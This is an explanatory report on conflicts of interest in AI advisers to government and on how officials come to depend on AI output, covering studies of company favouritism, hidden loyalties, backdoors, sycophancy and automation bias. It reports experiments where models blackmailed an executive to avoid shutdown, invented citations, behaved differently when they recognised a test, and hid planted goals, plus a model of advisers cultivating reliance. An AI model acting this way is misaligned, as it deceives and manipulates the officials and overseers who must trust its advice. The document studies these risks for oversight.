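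The remedy for this favouritism depends on its cause. Finke and Casper consider three possible causes: the company intended it, its training choices produced it by accident, or the model developed a goal of protecting the company. They cite Anthropic's published principles for Claude as possible evidence of intention, because under those principles Claude should be cautious about harming the company's reputation through its own actions. But under the same principles, Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when deciding how to help users. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

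Part of the favouritism may come from telling a model who it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models given true or false identities preferred whichever company matched the identity. Models told they were Kingo, an invented model, strongly preferred its invented maker, Ramp AI. A ministry could therefore check whether a model's advice on AI regulation changes when the name in the model's instructions is changed.

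Commercial bias can also favour companies with no connection to the model. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asked three models to recommend one of ten skincare products that differed only in brand name. Nine of the brands were invented, and the models never recommended any of them. Some preference for a familiar name may be reasonable, since a shopper can find reviews of it. But a ministry that must treat bidders equally would have a problem if its AI adviser always preferred the supplier with the most online coverage.

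### Hidden loyalties and the model's own goals

A hidden loyalty is an AI model's concealed tendency to advance a particular person's or organisation's interests whenever an opportunity arises. For example, a model with such a loyalty to an individual might leave evidence against that person out of an intelligence summary. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the American think tank Foundation for American Innovation, distinguishes a hidden loyalty from a general ideological bias and from a backdoor, which produces a covert action only when a specific trigger appears.

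The commentary's evidence on hidden loyalties comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately planted concealed behaviour in models. The commentary cites no case of a hidden loyalty found in a government system. In a 2024 experiment, simple attempts to remove a backdoor taught the models to hide their reasoning instead. These experiments show that concealed behaviour is possible and hard to remove, but they can't show how common it is.

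The beneficiary might be part of the government itself. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US executive branch buys AI, grants licences to export chips, enforces competition law and evaluates AI models. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. A company that the government both buys from and regulates may adjust its models to suit an administration without being asked. An official in that administration might welcome the result, but it would conflict with the duty to apply the law to everyone.

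A model could also develop goals that nobody chose. CNAS describes experiments in which Anthropic researchers placed leading models in simulated companies and gave them access to employees' emails. In one scenario, a model learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. Critics called the scenarios unrealistic, and the researchers acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to combine so many prompts to misbehave. CNAS replies that when a model fails even in a contrived setting, its developer can promise less about how it will behave in other settings.

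In tests on conversations representative of real use, GPT-5 also sometimes deceived users by inventing facts and citations that its own reasoning contradicted. This may come from training that rewards answers for looking complete, and it need not involve any long-term goal. None of these tests measured whether a model's own goals changed its advice on public policy, so the evidence that such goals create a conflict in government advice is indirect.

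### What a known conflict costs

An official who knows about a conflict can only partly allow for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, explains why with a model of cheap talk, the economists' term for advice that costs nothing to give and that nobody can prove true when it is given. In Denisenko and colleagues' model, by contrast, the adviser could hide its evidence but not falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes these as the two main approaches to studying direct communication. Advice from a language model can be of either kind. The minister can check a quotation against the original document, but not a judgement that flood risk is "serious".

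In a simple version of the model, the right policy, ω, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The adviser knows ω and sends the official a message, and the official then chooses a policy, a. The official loses (a − ω)² and the adviser loses (a − ω − b)², so the official wants a to equal ω, while the adviser wants it to be higher by b. Both know b. For example, if the policy is a flood budget, where 0 stands for no money and 1 for £2 billion, b = 0.12 means the adviser always wants £240 million more than the right amount.

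The adviser can't credibly report an exact figure. If the minister believed every figure, the adviser would add £240 million to the right one. Knowing this, the minister would subtract £240 million, so the adviser would add £480 million instead.

Vague messages can still work. Suppose the adviser says only "low" or "high", depending on whether ω is below or above some split, t. After "low", the official's best choice is the middle of the lower range, t/2. After "high", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + t)/2. An adviser who sees ω exactly at the split must be indifferent between the two messages, or it would do better by moving the split. It wants t + b, which must therefore lie halfway between the official's two choices:

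t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], so t = ½ − 2b.

When b = 0.12, the split is at 0.26 and the official chooses 0.13 or 0.63. In the flood example, "low" means the right budget is below £520 million. The minister spends £260 million after hearing "low" and £1.26 billion after hearing "high".

A third message is not possible. By the same reasoning, each range must be longer than the one below it by 4b, or 0.48. Even if the lowest range had no length, three ranges would need a total length of 0 + 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.44, but only 1 is available.

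A range of length ℓ contains ω with probability ℓ and leaves an average squared error of ℓ²/12. The official's expected loss is therefore (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. Without advice, he would choose 0.5 and have an expected loss of 1/12, or about 0.083. The known conflict makes the advice much less informative, but the advice still reduces his expected loss by 58%.

The table shows how the loss grows with the bias. The values for biases between 0 and 0.25 come from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), which calculated them for a test of language models.

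| Adviser's bias, b | Most messages that can survive | Official's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 0 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

These are the best possible results for each bias. A worse outcome is also possible, in which the official ignores all the advice and the adviser has no reason to make it useful.

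An official facing a bias of 0.12 would do better to follow the adviser's recommendation. The policy would then always be 0.12 too high, and his loss would be about 0.12², or 0.014, which is less than the 0.035 he loses by treating the advice with suspicion. This works only if the bias is small, and above about 0.29, following the adviser is worse than having no advice. The errors would also all be in the same direction, so the same taxpayers would pay for excessively high walls every year. In practice, the official can't tell whether the bias is 0.12 or 0.4 unless someone has measured it.

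### Advice that aims to please

The adviser in this model always wants a higher number, whoever the official is. An adviser that seeks approval may instead tilt its advice in opposite directions for different officials. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) studies an AI that knows more than its user and values both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The AI therefore has a reason to shift its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

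Suppose a minister opposes new taxes and hopes that flood risk is low. His AI adviser describes two towns, one with a 30% risk and one with a 50% risk, as facing "moderate" risk. If the minister expects the adviser to understate risk, he can assume that "moderate" means worse than it sounds, but he still can't tell the two towns apart. Egorov and Sonin find that users who anticipate the distortion can filter out its predictable political part but still learn less, because the AI's messages vary less with the facts.

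A minister who doesn't foresee the tilt instead takes "moderate" as independent evidence that his view was right. A colleague who favours flood spending may hear that the same towns face "severe" risk and become surer of the opposite view. In Egorov and Sonin's model, users who underestimate the AI's incentive to please them mistake answers tailored to their politics for information, and this can polarise them.

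In the model, less-informed users receive less informative and more slanted advice, so the officials who know the least are the most exposed to distortion. The distortion is also worst when a user's political preferences and prior beliefs conflict, as with a minister who dislikes flood spending but suspects that the risk is high. It is smaller when the two align, contrary to the usual idea of an echo chamber.

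The model represents training that rewards approval by assuming that the AI values the user's feelings. Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment supports the assumption that ordinary chatbots favour the view a user already leans towards. But their participants did not become more polarised, so the information in the advice outweighed the distortion in those tasks.

Warning users that a model is biased can make them less likely to accept accurate information from it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which was meant to correct it. A short message claiming that the model was biased against the participant's political side made it less persuasive, so people who trusted the warning had less chance of learning something true. A minister who is told only that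 an adviser is "biased", and not how much or in which direction, may likewise discount its sound advice.

### What models do with an assigned bias

Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested language models in Crawford and Sobel's game. They told each model the true state, its bias and how it would score, and asked it to send one message to a receiver. The test used eight models and 39,569 calls, with biases from 0 to 0.12.

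The models mostly reported the truth plus their bias. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. In the flood example, a model with a bias of 0.12, told that the right budget was £1 billion, would typically recommend £1.24 billion. Telling the models to maximise their own score, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it from such exaggerated messages and recover the truth. On a scale from 0 (the messages reveal nothing) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models' messages averaged about 0.82 at a bias of 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the two vague messages that the theory allows. The model averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16.4% of its answers.

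Some models could be strategically vague when prompted. The four reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias, when the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allowed. The other four models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered a textbook formula rather than worked it out.

The results do not show that AI advisers are honest, because vagueness would not have helped the models in this test. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned from earlier messages how to correct for each model's exaggeration. A model with a bias of 0.12 loses about 0.014 against such a receiver by stating the truth plus its bias, and about 0.050 by using the two vague messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their test does not show what models would do where vagueness would benefit them. They also had to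 correct the program after registering their plans, because it had misread messages that gave ranges. The work is a preprint that other researchers have not yet confirmed.

The researchers also assigned the bias and stated its size in the prompt, so the model may simply have been following instructions when it added the bias to the truth. No prompt states the size of a bias that comes from training, so the model may not be able to report it, and the minister doesn't know how much to subtract. He could learn this only by comparing many recommendations with the right answers, which he seldom finds out.

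*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) has the same limitation. In one task, an AI advised people on how a city should divide extra money among public safety, veterans, schools and welfare. The researchers instructed it to respond as a radical Republican or a radical Democrat without mentioning the party. This design can measure how much a known bias changes people's budgets, but not whether a model would favour public safety over schools without being instructed to.

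### Measuring the conflict

Paired prompts can detect a bias that nobody instructed the model to have. A ministry writes two versions of a question that differ only in who benefits, asks the model each one many times, and compares the answers. For example, it could describe two bids for a flood wall and swap the companies' names. If the model picks the same bid 62% of the time under one name and 50% under the other, the name has affected the advice. The ministry needs a large sample, because with 200 answers to each version, chance alone can easily produce a difference of up to about ten percentage points.

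The change must not alter the correct answer. Betley and colleagues recognised that their question about the AI bubble might not meet this condition, since a user who mentions an investment in Anthropic may want to know about Anthropic in particular. They therefore used a second question, in which the user asked whether any company would achieve human-level AI with language models, and the company appeared only as a tag on a critical tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still gave answers more favourable to Anthropic's side of the argument when the tweet tagged Anthropic.

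Egorov and Sonin propose a related test for approval-seeking. Researchers vary a user's stated political preferences and prior beliefs independently of each other and observe how the advice changes. From this they can work out how strongly the AI responds to the facts, even when they can't change the facts. The test would suit questions such as next year's flood risk, where a ministry has no correct answer to compare with the advice.

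Paired prompts detect only the biases that someone thinks to test for. A model that always recommends building walls over moving people out of danger would pass a test that only swaps one wall builder's name for another's. If the swap doesn't change the advice, the model may also just have no preference between those two builders, and its advice may still be biased in cases where it does have a preference.

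A ministry can check for broader bias in a model's recommendations by comparing them with those of a neutral panel. The panel should consist of people who understand the subject and have nothing to gain from the decision. They answer the same questions without seeing the model's advice, and the ministry looks for differences that consistently favour one group. Flood engineers might have no preference between suppliers but share a professional preference for flood walls, so the panel should also include people such as planners and emergency doctors.

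Comparing a model with other companies' models is cheaper than using a human panel, and Finke and Casper did this. The comparison works if only one company's models have the bias. In *Incumbent Advantage*, however, all three models preferred the known brand, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses earlier experiments in which language models preferred model-written text and people did not. It finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing over other models' writing, though its author runs a company that sells measurements of how AI describes brands. If the finding is right, every model might favour grant applications written with AI, and only a human panel would expose the bias.

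All these comparisons may miss some objectives, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. According to CNAS, in some evaluations Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated in over 80% of cases that it might be in a test, compared with under 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

Auditors looking for hidden objectives therefore examine the inside of the model and how its developer trained it. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. A team that could only question the model failed. Most outside auditors can do no more than that, and neither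 can a ministry that buys a chatbot as an online service.

One experiment can't establish that questioning a model will always fail to reveal a hidden goal, and better methods may make questioning more effective. Even auditors with full access to a model can't prove that it has no hidden goal, because they may miss it. An audit that finds no hidden goal is more reassuring to an official if the same auditors have recently found goals planted to test them.

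The auditor's independence also matters. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that US executive branch agencies have good reason to look for a model's loyalty to a company or a foreign power, but not for loyalty to the executive itself. It wants Congress to assign these audits to GAO, its own audit office, or to a new body outside the executive's control. Either would need legal power to obtain the model's weights and training data, since the auditors who could only question the model missed the planted goal.

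## Dependence of the decision on AI output

A decision depends on an AI adviser's output if the official would have decided differently with a different output or none. In the flood-budget example, the advice accounts for £400 million of the £1.2 billion budget.

Removing an AI's output and changing it are separate tests of whether a decision depends on it, and they can give different results. Suppose a minister approves whatever the model recommends, and for a year the model happens to recommend what she would have chosen alone. She would have made the same decisions without the model, but different recommendations would have changed them. A ministry that only tested what happens without the model would find no dependence, and might not expect her decisions to change when the supplier updates the model.

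Dependence can improve a decision, since an official who follows an accurate flood forecast will usually decide better than one who ignores it. The adviser's accuracy and bias determine whether he should follow the forecast, not whether his decision depends on it.

### Use, trust and agreement

An official can consult an AI adviser every day without depending on it. For example, a flood engineer might ask a chatbot to criticise each of her designs, read the reply, and always build what she had planned. If she would have kept her plan whatever the reply said, her decisions do not depend on the chatbot, even if usage logs show that she is one of its heaviest users.

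An official who consults an AI adviser only once can still depend on it heavily. Suppose a minister asks for ways to protect a town from flooding, and the model lists a higher river wall, dredging and a pumping station, and recommends the wall. The minister studies the costs himself and chooses the pumping station, but he would have moved the most exposed homes if the list had included that option. His decision therefore depended on the model's list even though he rejected its recommendation.

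Use can also fall while a tool remains valuable. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* evaluates a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits. The chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40% in a randomised trial, but use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot. A caseworker who learns to open the chatbot only for the hardest cases will use it less, even if she depends on it completely for those.

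Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for example, asked participants how persuasive and likeable an AI adviser was and how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation. People's answers may not match what they do. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public of similar age and education. The two groups reported almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

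Agreement between officials and an AI adviser is also weak evidence of dependence. Suppose 95 of 100 benefit claims are plainly valid, the AI recommends approving all 100, and a careful official approves only the 95. She agrees with the AI on 95% of claims even if she never looked at its recommendations. An official who copied every recommendation would agree on 100%, only five percentage points more.

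### Measures of dependence

For decisions about an amount, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose an official first estimates that a flood barrier will cost £100 million. The AI adviser's estimate is £160 million, and the official then revises the figure to £145 million. The weight of advice is (145 − 100)/(160 − 100) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the official had kept the first estimate and 1 if the official had adopted the AI's.

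The official must record a first estimate before seeing the advice, because people who already know the advice may misremember what they thought before. The official might also have revised the estimate without any advice. Suppose the official moves from £100 million to £145 million after seeing the advice, while similar officials who think again on their own move from £100 million to £120 million on average. The advice then probably accounts for about £25 million of the change rather than £45 million.

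The formula fails when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of £100 million, advice of £101 million and a final estimate of £103 million, the weight is 3, which has no sensible interpretation. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. Researchers usually have to exclude such cases, although advice that confirms an official's view may matter a good deal if it persuades the official to stop looking for evidence.

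Weight of advice also doesn't measure how a list of options influences a decision. The minister who chose the pumping station picked it from the model's three options, but the model had recommended a different one. Because weight of advice measures movement towards the recommendation, it would show no dependence.

For yes-or-no decisions with a known correct answer, researchers can count how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls these errors overreliance and underreliance. The two rates need to be considered together, as this invented example shows for three officials whose first answers conflict with the AI's. The last column assumes that the AI is wrong in half of these conflicts.

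| Official | Follows wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Decisions changed | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5% | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Ben | 60% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Carla | 10% | 20% | 45% | 85% |

Anna and Ben are equally accurate, but the advice changes twelve times as many of Ben's decisions. He follows it just as often when it is wrong as when it is right. Carla depends on the advice nearly as much as Ben, but mostly when it is right. A ministry would miss the difference between Anna and Ben if it looked only at accuracy, and would treat Ben and Carla as similar if it looked only at how often officials changed their minds.

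The most direct test of whether decisions depend on AI output is to withhold the AI from randomly chosen cases and compare those decisions with the rest. Random choice matters because officials who decide when to use the AI may save it for difficult cases, which would have worse outcomes with or without it.

The AI can change individual decisions even when such a trial finds an average difference of zero. Suppose officials approve 500 of 1,000 grant applications with the AI and would also approve 500 without it. The AI may have turned 100 refusals into approvals and 100 approvals into refusals. Researchers can detect this by giving the same applications to several officials, some with the AI and some without, and comparing the two groups' approval rates for each application.

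One way to test how much decisions depend on AI advice is to withhold it from half of the cases and compare the results. This suits benefit claims and grant applications, which arrive in large numbers. A government sets its flood budget only once a year, so it has too few decisions to split into groups. It can still ask the minister to write down a figure before reading the AI's, which gives at least one independent estimate to compare with the final decision.

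### Experiments with officials, cadets and caseworkers

In one set of experiments on algorithms in public administration, conducted before language models were in common use, participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. They showed no automation bias, but they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, appeared whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. An agency could therefore find little dependence on average even though officials depend heavily on advice that harms a particular group.

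Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 West Point cadets, who are future military officers, and 702 members of the public. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. After answering, most received a recommendation that the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials, participants could see all three features and so could check the recommendation themselves.

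The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all such trials, including those in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues considered only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

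They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people were more prone to distrust correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the analysis seems to include people whose first answer already matched the correct advice. The 702 participants each completed five easier trials, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so there should be about 1,560 trials with AI advice before any exclusions, and the analysis contains 1,592. People who already agreed with the advice had no reason to change their answer, so counting them as having rejected it would exaggerate underreliance.

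Rejecting correct advice can still be disastrous. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Members of the public of similar age and education responded almost equally to both descriptions. The difference may reflect the cadets' training, but the experiment cannot establish that, because the cadets also did better in the practice rounds and the public had taken the survey three years earlier, in 2022. The advice was a simple identification, so the experiment does not show how either group would respond to an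 answer supported by arguments generated by a language model.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested advice in the style of a language model on 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers helped people apply for food assistance but were not officials, and they had about four years' experience on average. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 saw no AI suggestions. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

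Caseworkers without chatbot suggestions answered 49% of questions correctly. Those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate scored about 27 percentage points higher, and even chatbots that were only 53% to 73% accurate raised scores by 8 points on average. However, on the easiest questions, which caseworkers without suggestions had answered best, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by two-thirds. A mediocre chatbot may therefore help caseworkers on average while causing errors in simple cases that they would have got right alone.

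The caseworkers also ignored much good advice. On the hardest questions, the control group scored 22%, and caseworkers with a perfect chatbot scored 65%, so they got about a third of these questions wrong with the right answer on the screen. Caseworkers' accuracy levelled off as the chatbot's accuracy rose above about 80%, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau". They suggest that the caseworkers could not tell how good the advice was.

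Only 63% of the study's participants passed an attention check. The researchers kept the others in the main analysis because distraction is part of a caseworker's job, and excluding them did not change the direction of the results. But the caseworkers were answering test questions, and they might have checked suggestions more carefully if a wrong answer could have made a real family lose its food assistance.

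*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a language model on government officials, conducted with Colorado state staff who decide claims for unemployment benefit. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, these adjudicators write follow-up questions to both. The researchers' system suggested topics to investigate and drafted questions, which the adjudicators could edit, delete or add to. In a randomised trial on real past cases, a quality team compared questions written by the model alone, by adjudicators with the model and by adjudicators without it.

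Questions written with the AI were much better than those in the historical records, and the adjudicators rated the system highly. But the AI improved neither quality nor speed compared with adjudicators who worked without it in the same trial. If Colorado had compared the results only with its old records, it would have credited the AI with an improvement that staff also made without it. One possible reason for the staff's improvement is that adjudicators take more care in a trial than in an ordinary week with a full caseload.

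Despite these results, the system may have influenced which questions some adjudicators asked, since Magesh and colleagues found that it may have reduced differences between adjudicators. A change in questions can matter even when the average quality stays the same. For example, if the system never suggests asking about unsafe working conditions, a claimant who quit for that reason may lose a benefit because nobody asked about it.

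How a system presents its advice can change how much people depend on it. Li and colleagues had an AI model predict people's incomes and whether defendants would reoffend, and asked GPT-4 to explain how each fact about a person might support the prediction. The model was right 76% of the time about income and 62% about reoffending. The explanations did not significantly improve online participants' decisions, perhaps because GPT-4 was told to justify every prediction, even the wrong ones. In a second experiment, a program chose which explanations to show based on how earlier participants had reacted. Participants then made more accurate decisions and relied less on wrong predictions.

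*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) found a larger effect of presentation. Participants had to identify which legal provision applied to online content under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Some used a conventional system that explained its answer, and others used an "evaluative" system that helped them weigh evidence for and against several answers. When the AI was wrong, participants chose the right provision 74% of the time with the evaluative system and 46% with the conventional one, in 150 trials each. A ministry could similarly ask its AI adviser for the case for and against each flood defence instead of a recommendation, but the minister would still depend on the AI for the list of defences.

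Earlier studies may have overstated automation bias among experts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed experiments on AI advice with explanations. Many of those that found automation bias had recruited online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing tasks that fitted their work. Some other studies that matched experts to real tasks did find automation bias, but their evidence for it was much weaker.

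The Los Angeles trial partly contradicts this pattern, since experienced caseworkers often followed wrong suggestions about a programme they knew. However, they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Automation bias seems to vary with the situation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the task, the interface and accountability among the reasons. A ministry that wants to know how much its staff depend on AI when they draft a budget therefore needs a trial on its own work, because it can learn little about this from an experiment on cadets identifying aircraft.

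### Persuasion

An AI adviser may also change a decision through argument: a minister who has already formed a view may change it after a long conversation with a chatbot. Persuasion experiments measure this dependence directly if they randomly assign some people to a conversation without arguments on the subject, because those people's views show what the others would have thought without the AI's arguments.

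*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared a chatbot with a human appeal on immigration, using a control group. The chatbot raised support for immigration by 0.363 on the study's index and the human appeal by 0.349, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.601). On one question, about college tuition, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.155 immediately afterward to 0.069 when the researchers asked again later. The human appeal's effect faded by a similar amount. About a third of the later answers were missing, so the rate of fading is uncertain. More capable models have come out since and may be more persuasive.

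Participants in the experiment had no duty to decide anything and no staff to consult. A minister hears from officials, colleagues and interest groups who will attack a weak argument, and may also have taken a public position. These differences probably make a minister harder to persuade in one conversation. But a minister may talk to the same adviser every day, and needs to stay persuaded only until he signs, so an effect that fades after a month could still determine a flood budget he approves before then.

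### How an adviser can build reliance

Dependence can also grow with use. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds that it is usually right and stops checking. A year later, he follows every turn and could not find the route alone. The paper's mathematical model describes an adviser whose messages can cause such dependence.

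In the model, an official and an adviser interact over many rounds. In round t, the official does what the message directs with probability ε_t, and otherwise does what he would have done anyway. Oberman calls ε_t the influence coefficient. It measures dependence in the sense of what would happen if the output were different. It changes from one round to the next according to

ε_(t+1) = (1 − δ) × ε_t + η × (1 − ε_t).

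Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η is how strongly the latest message builds it. η is 0 for a plain answer and higher for a flattering or engaging one. For example, suppose the official follows 20% of messages, δ is 5% a round, and η is 10%. His reliance in the next round is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 27%. The growth slows as reliance rises, because η applies only to the share of messages he does not yet follow. If the adviser keeps sending such messages, reliance settles at η/(η + δ), or about 67%.

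The adviser's objective is to gain the official's approval. In each round, it can send the most helpful answer or a message that cultivates reliance. The cultivating message is slightly less useful, so it immediately reduces approval by c units. But an official who relies on the adviser questions its answers less and rates them more highly, so each increase in ε raises approval by α times that amount in every later round. Whether this gain outweighs the initial loss depends on how many rounds are left and how much weight the adviser gives to later approval.

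Oberman's main example sets c = 0.1, α = 1 and η = 0.01, with no fading. The adviser values approval in the next round at 95% of approval now. If reliance starts at zero, one cultivating message costs 0.1 and gains 0.01 in each later round. In a session of 15 rounds, a message in the first round has 14 later rounds in which to pay off:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097.

This gain is less than the cost of 0.1, so the adviser never cultivates reliance. Adding a sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, which makes it worthwhile to cultivate reliance in the first round.

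The change at 16 rounds is small. By the second round, only 14 later rounds remain, so the adviser cultivates reliance just once, and the official's reliance reaches only 1%. The effect is much larger in a relationship with no fixed end. With the same numbers, the formulas imply that the adviser cultivates reliance for 64 rounds, after which the official follows about 47% of its messages. From then on, it gives only helpful answers, because the remaining gains are too small to justify cultivating more reliance. If it values the next round at 99% instead of 95%, it continues until reliance is about 90%.

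In this example, an adviser that values the next round less than about 91% as much as the current one never cultivates reliance, however long the relationship lasts. One that values it more can advise plainly in short sessions and manipulate in a long relationship, with the same aims in both. A test in short sessions would not detect the difference. Establishing at the start that the official ignores the adviser would not help either, because the adviser's later messages can change that.

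In the model, reliance matters even if the adviser is harmless. Suppose the adviser always recommends what the official would have done anyway. His decisions are as good as before, but if he follows 60% of its messages, he would also follow 60% of harmful ones if the adviser sent them. The minister who approved every recommendation during a year in which the AI's advice happened to match her own judgment is in the same position.

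### What a cap and a reset can limit

Oberman considers two ways to limit this process. A cap keeps reliance below a fixed level whatever the adviser does. A reset returns reliance to a starting level after a fixed number of rounds.

A cap limits how much the official can lose from following future messages. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to him, and γ is the value of the next round relative to the current one, he can lose at most the cap divided by (1 − γ)². With γ = 0.95, all future rounds together are worth at most 20, and a cap of 1% limits the loss to 4. A cap of 5% limits it to 20, which is the most he could lose anyway, so it gives no protection. The limit is tighter in Oberman's example with the 15-round sessions, because decisions have no lasting effects. A cap of 20% there limits the loss to 20% of the value of each round.

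A cap on reliance still leaves the adviser a reason to cultivate reliance below the limit. Lowering the cap later also can't reverse decisions the official has already made, such as approving homes on a flood plain that people now live in. Suppose an adviser recommends building the homes in every round, and the cap keeps the official's chance of following the advice at 2% per round. Over 50 rounds, the chance that he approves them at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

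In the main example, resetting reliance to zero after every 15 rounds removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate it. But the reset does not limit the adviser's influence within a session. An official who starts each session willing to follow 60% of messages is still exposed to bad advice from the first round. Like a cap, a reset also does not undo past decisions.

A ministry can delete a chatbot's record of past conversations, but not the minister's habit of following its advice. Deleting the record might remove information that the chatbot uses to please him and still leave his reliance unchanged. The model's reset has to return reliance itself to a low level.

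These results are theorems about an adviser that chooses the best possible strategy for gaining approval over many rounds. Oberman does not show that any current model does this. Training that rewards a model only for each reply separately corresponds to an adviser that gives later rounds no value, which would never sacrifice approval now to build reliance. But if a flattering message wins more approval immediately, even an impatient adviser will use it to build reliance, because it gives up no approval by doing so. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which gives some support to the assumption that building reliance through flattery reduces immediate approval.

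The model also leaves out an important kind of dependence, in which advice changes the official's decision without his obeying it. In each round, the official either obeys the message or does what he would have done without it, so he can't use the advice to form a plan of his own. Oberman gives the example of a driver who receives an unexpected direction, infers that there is traffic ahead and takes a different route. Similarly, a minister who reads a recommendation for a higher wall may learn that the river is more dangerous than he thought and decide to move homes instead.

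The numbers in the example are also invented. Nobody has measured how much a flattering message raises an official's reliance, so a ministry can't conclude that 15-round sessions are safe. A cap needs people to enforce it, and Oberman notes that those people may use the same AI systems.

### Loss of skill

An official who relies on an AI adviser may become worse at deciding without it. Losing the adviser then does more harm, even if the official relies on it no more than before. Suppose a flood official's unaided cost estimates are wrong by £20 million on average, and an AI adviser's by £15 million. Withdrawing the AI would add £5 million to the average error. If two years without practice raised the official's own average error to £50 million, withdrawing the AI would add £35 million.

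The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how automation bias could contribute to officials' loss of skill by discouraging them from reasoning actively and checking outputs. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not show how much skill officials have lost. To measure that, researchers would need to test officials working without AI, both before they start using it and months later, and compare them with similar officials who never used it. The trials with cadets, caseworkers and adjudicators compared people who received different advice over a short period, so they cannot measure this loss.

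New officials have less skill to lose, but they may never acquire it. Magesh and colleagues observed that inexperienced adjudicators in Colorado find it hard to learn to write good follow-up questions, and hoped that suggestions from the model would help them learn faster. The suggestions might help if adjudicators study why they are useful. An adjudicator who only accepts them may produce good questions from the first week but still be unable to write them alone after a year.

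Loss of skill also complicates trials that withhold the AI from some cases. If officials do badly on those cases after two years of use, the trial shows that their decisions now depend on the AI, but not that their decisions are better than before the AI was introduced, because part of the difference may come from the officials' own decline. An agency can separate this decline from any improvement by measuring how well its staff perform before it introduces the AI. For example, the caseworkers in Los Angeles who had no suggestions scored 49%. If similar caseworkers scored 40% unaided after two years with a chatbot, and 49% with it, the trial would show a gain of nine percentage points although they were no more accurate than before.

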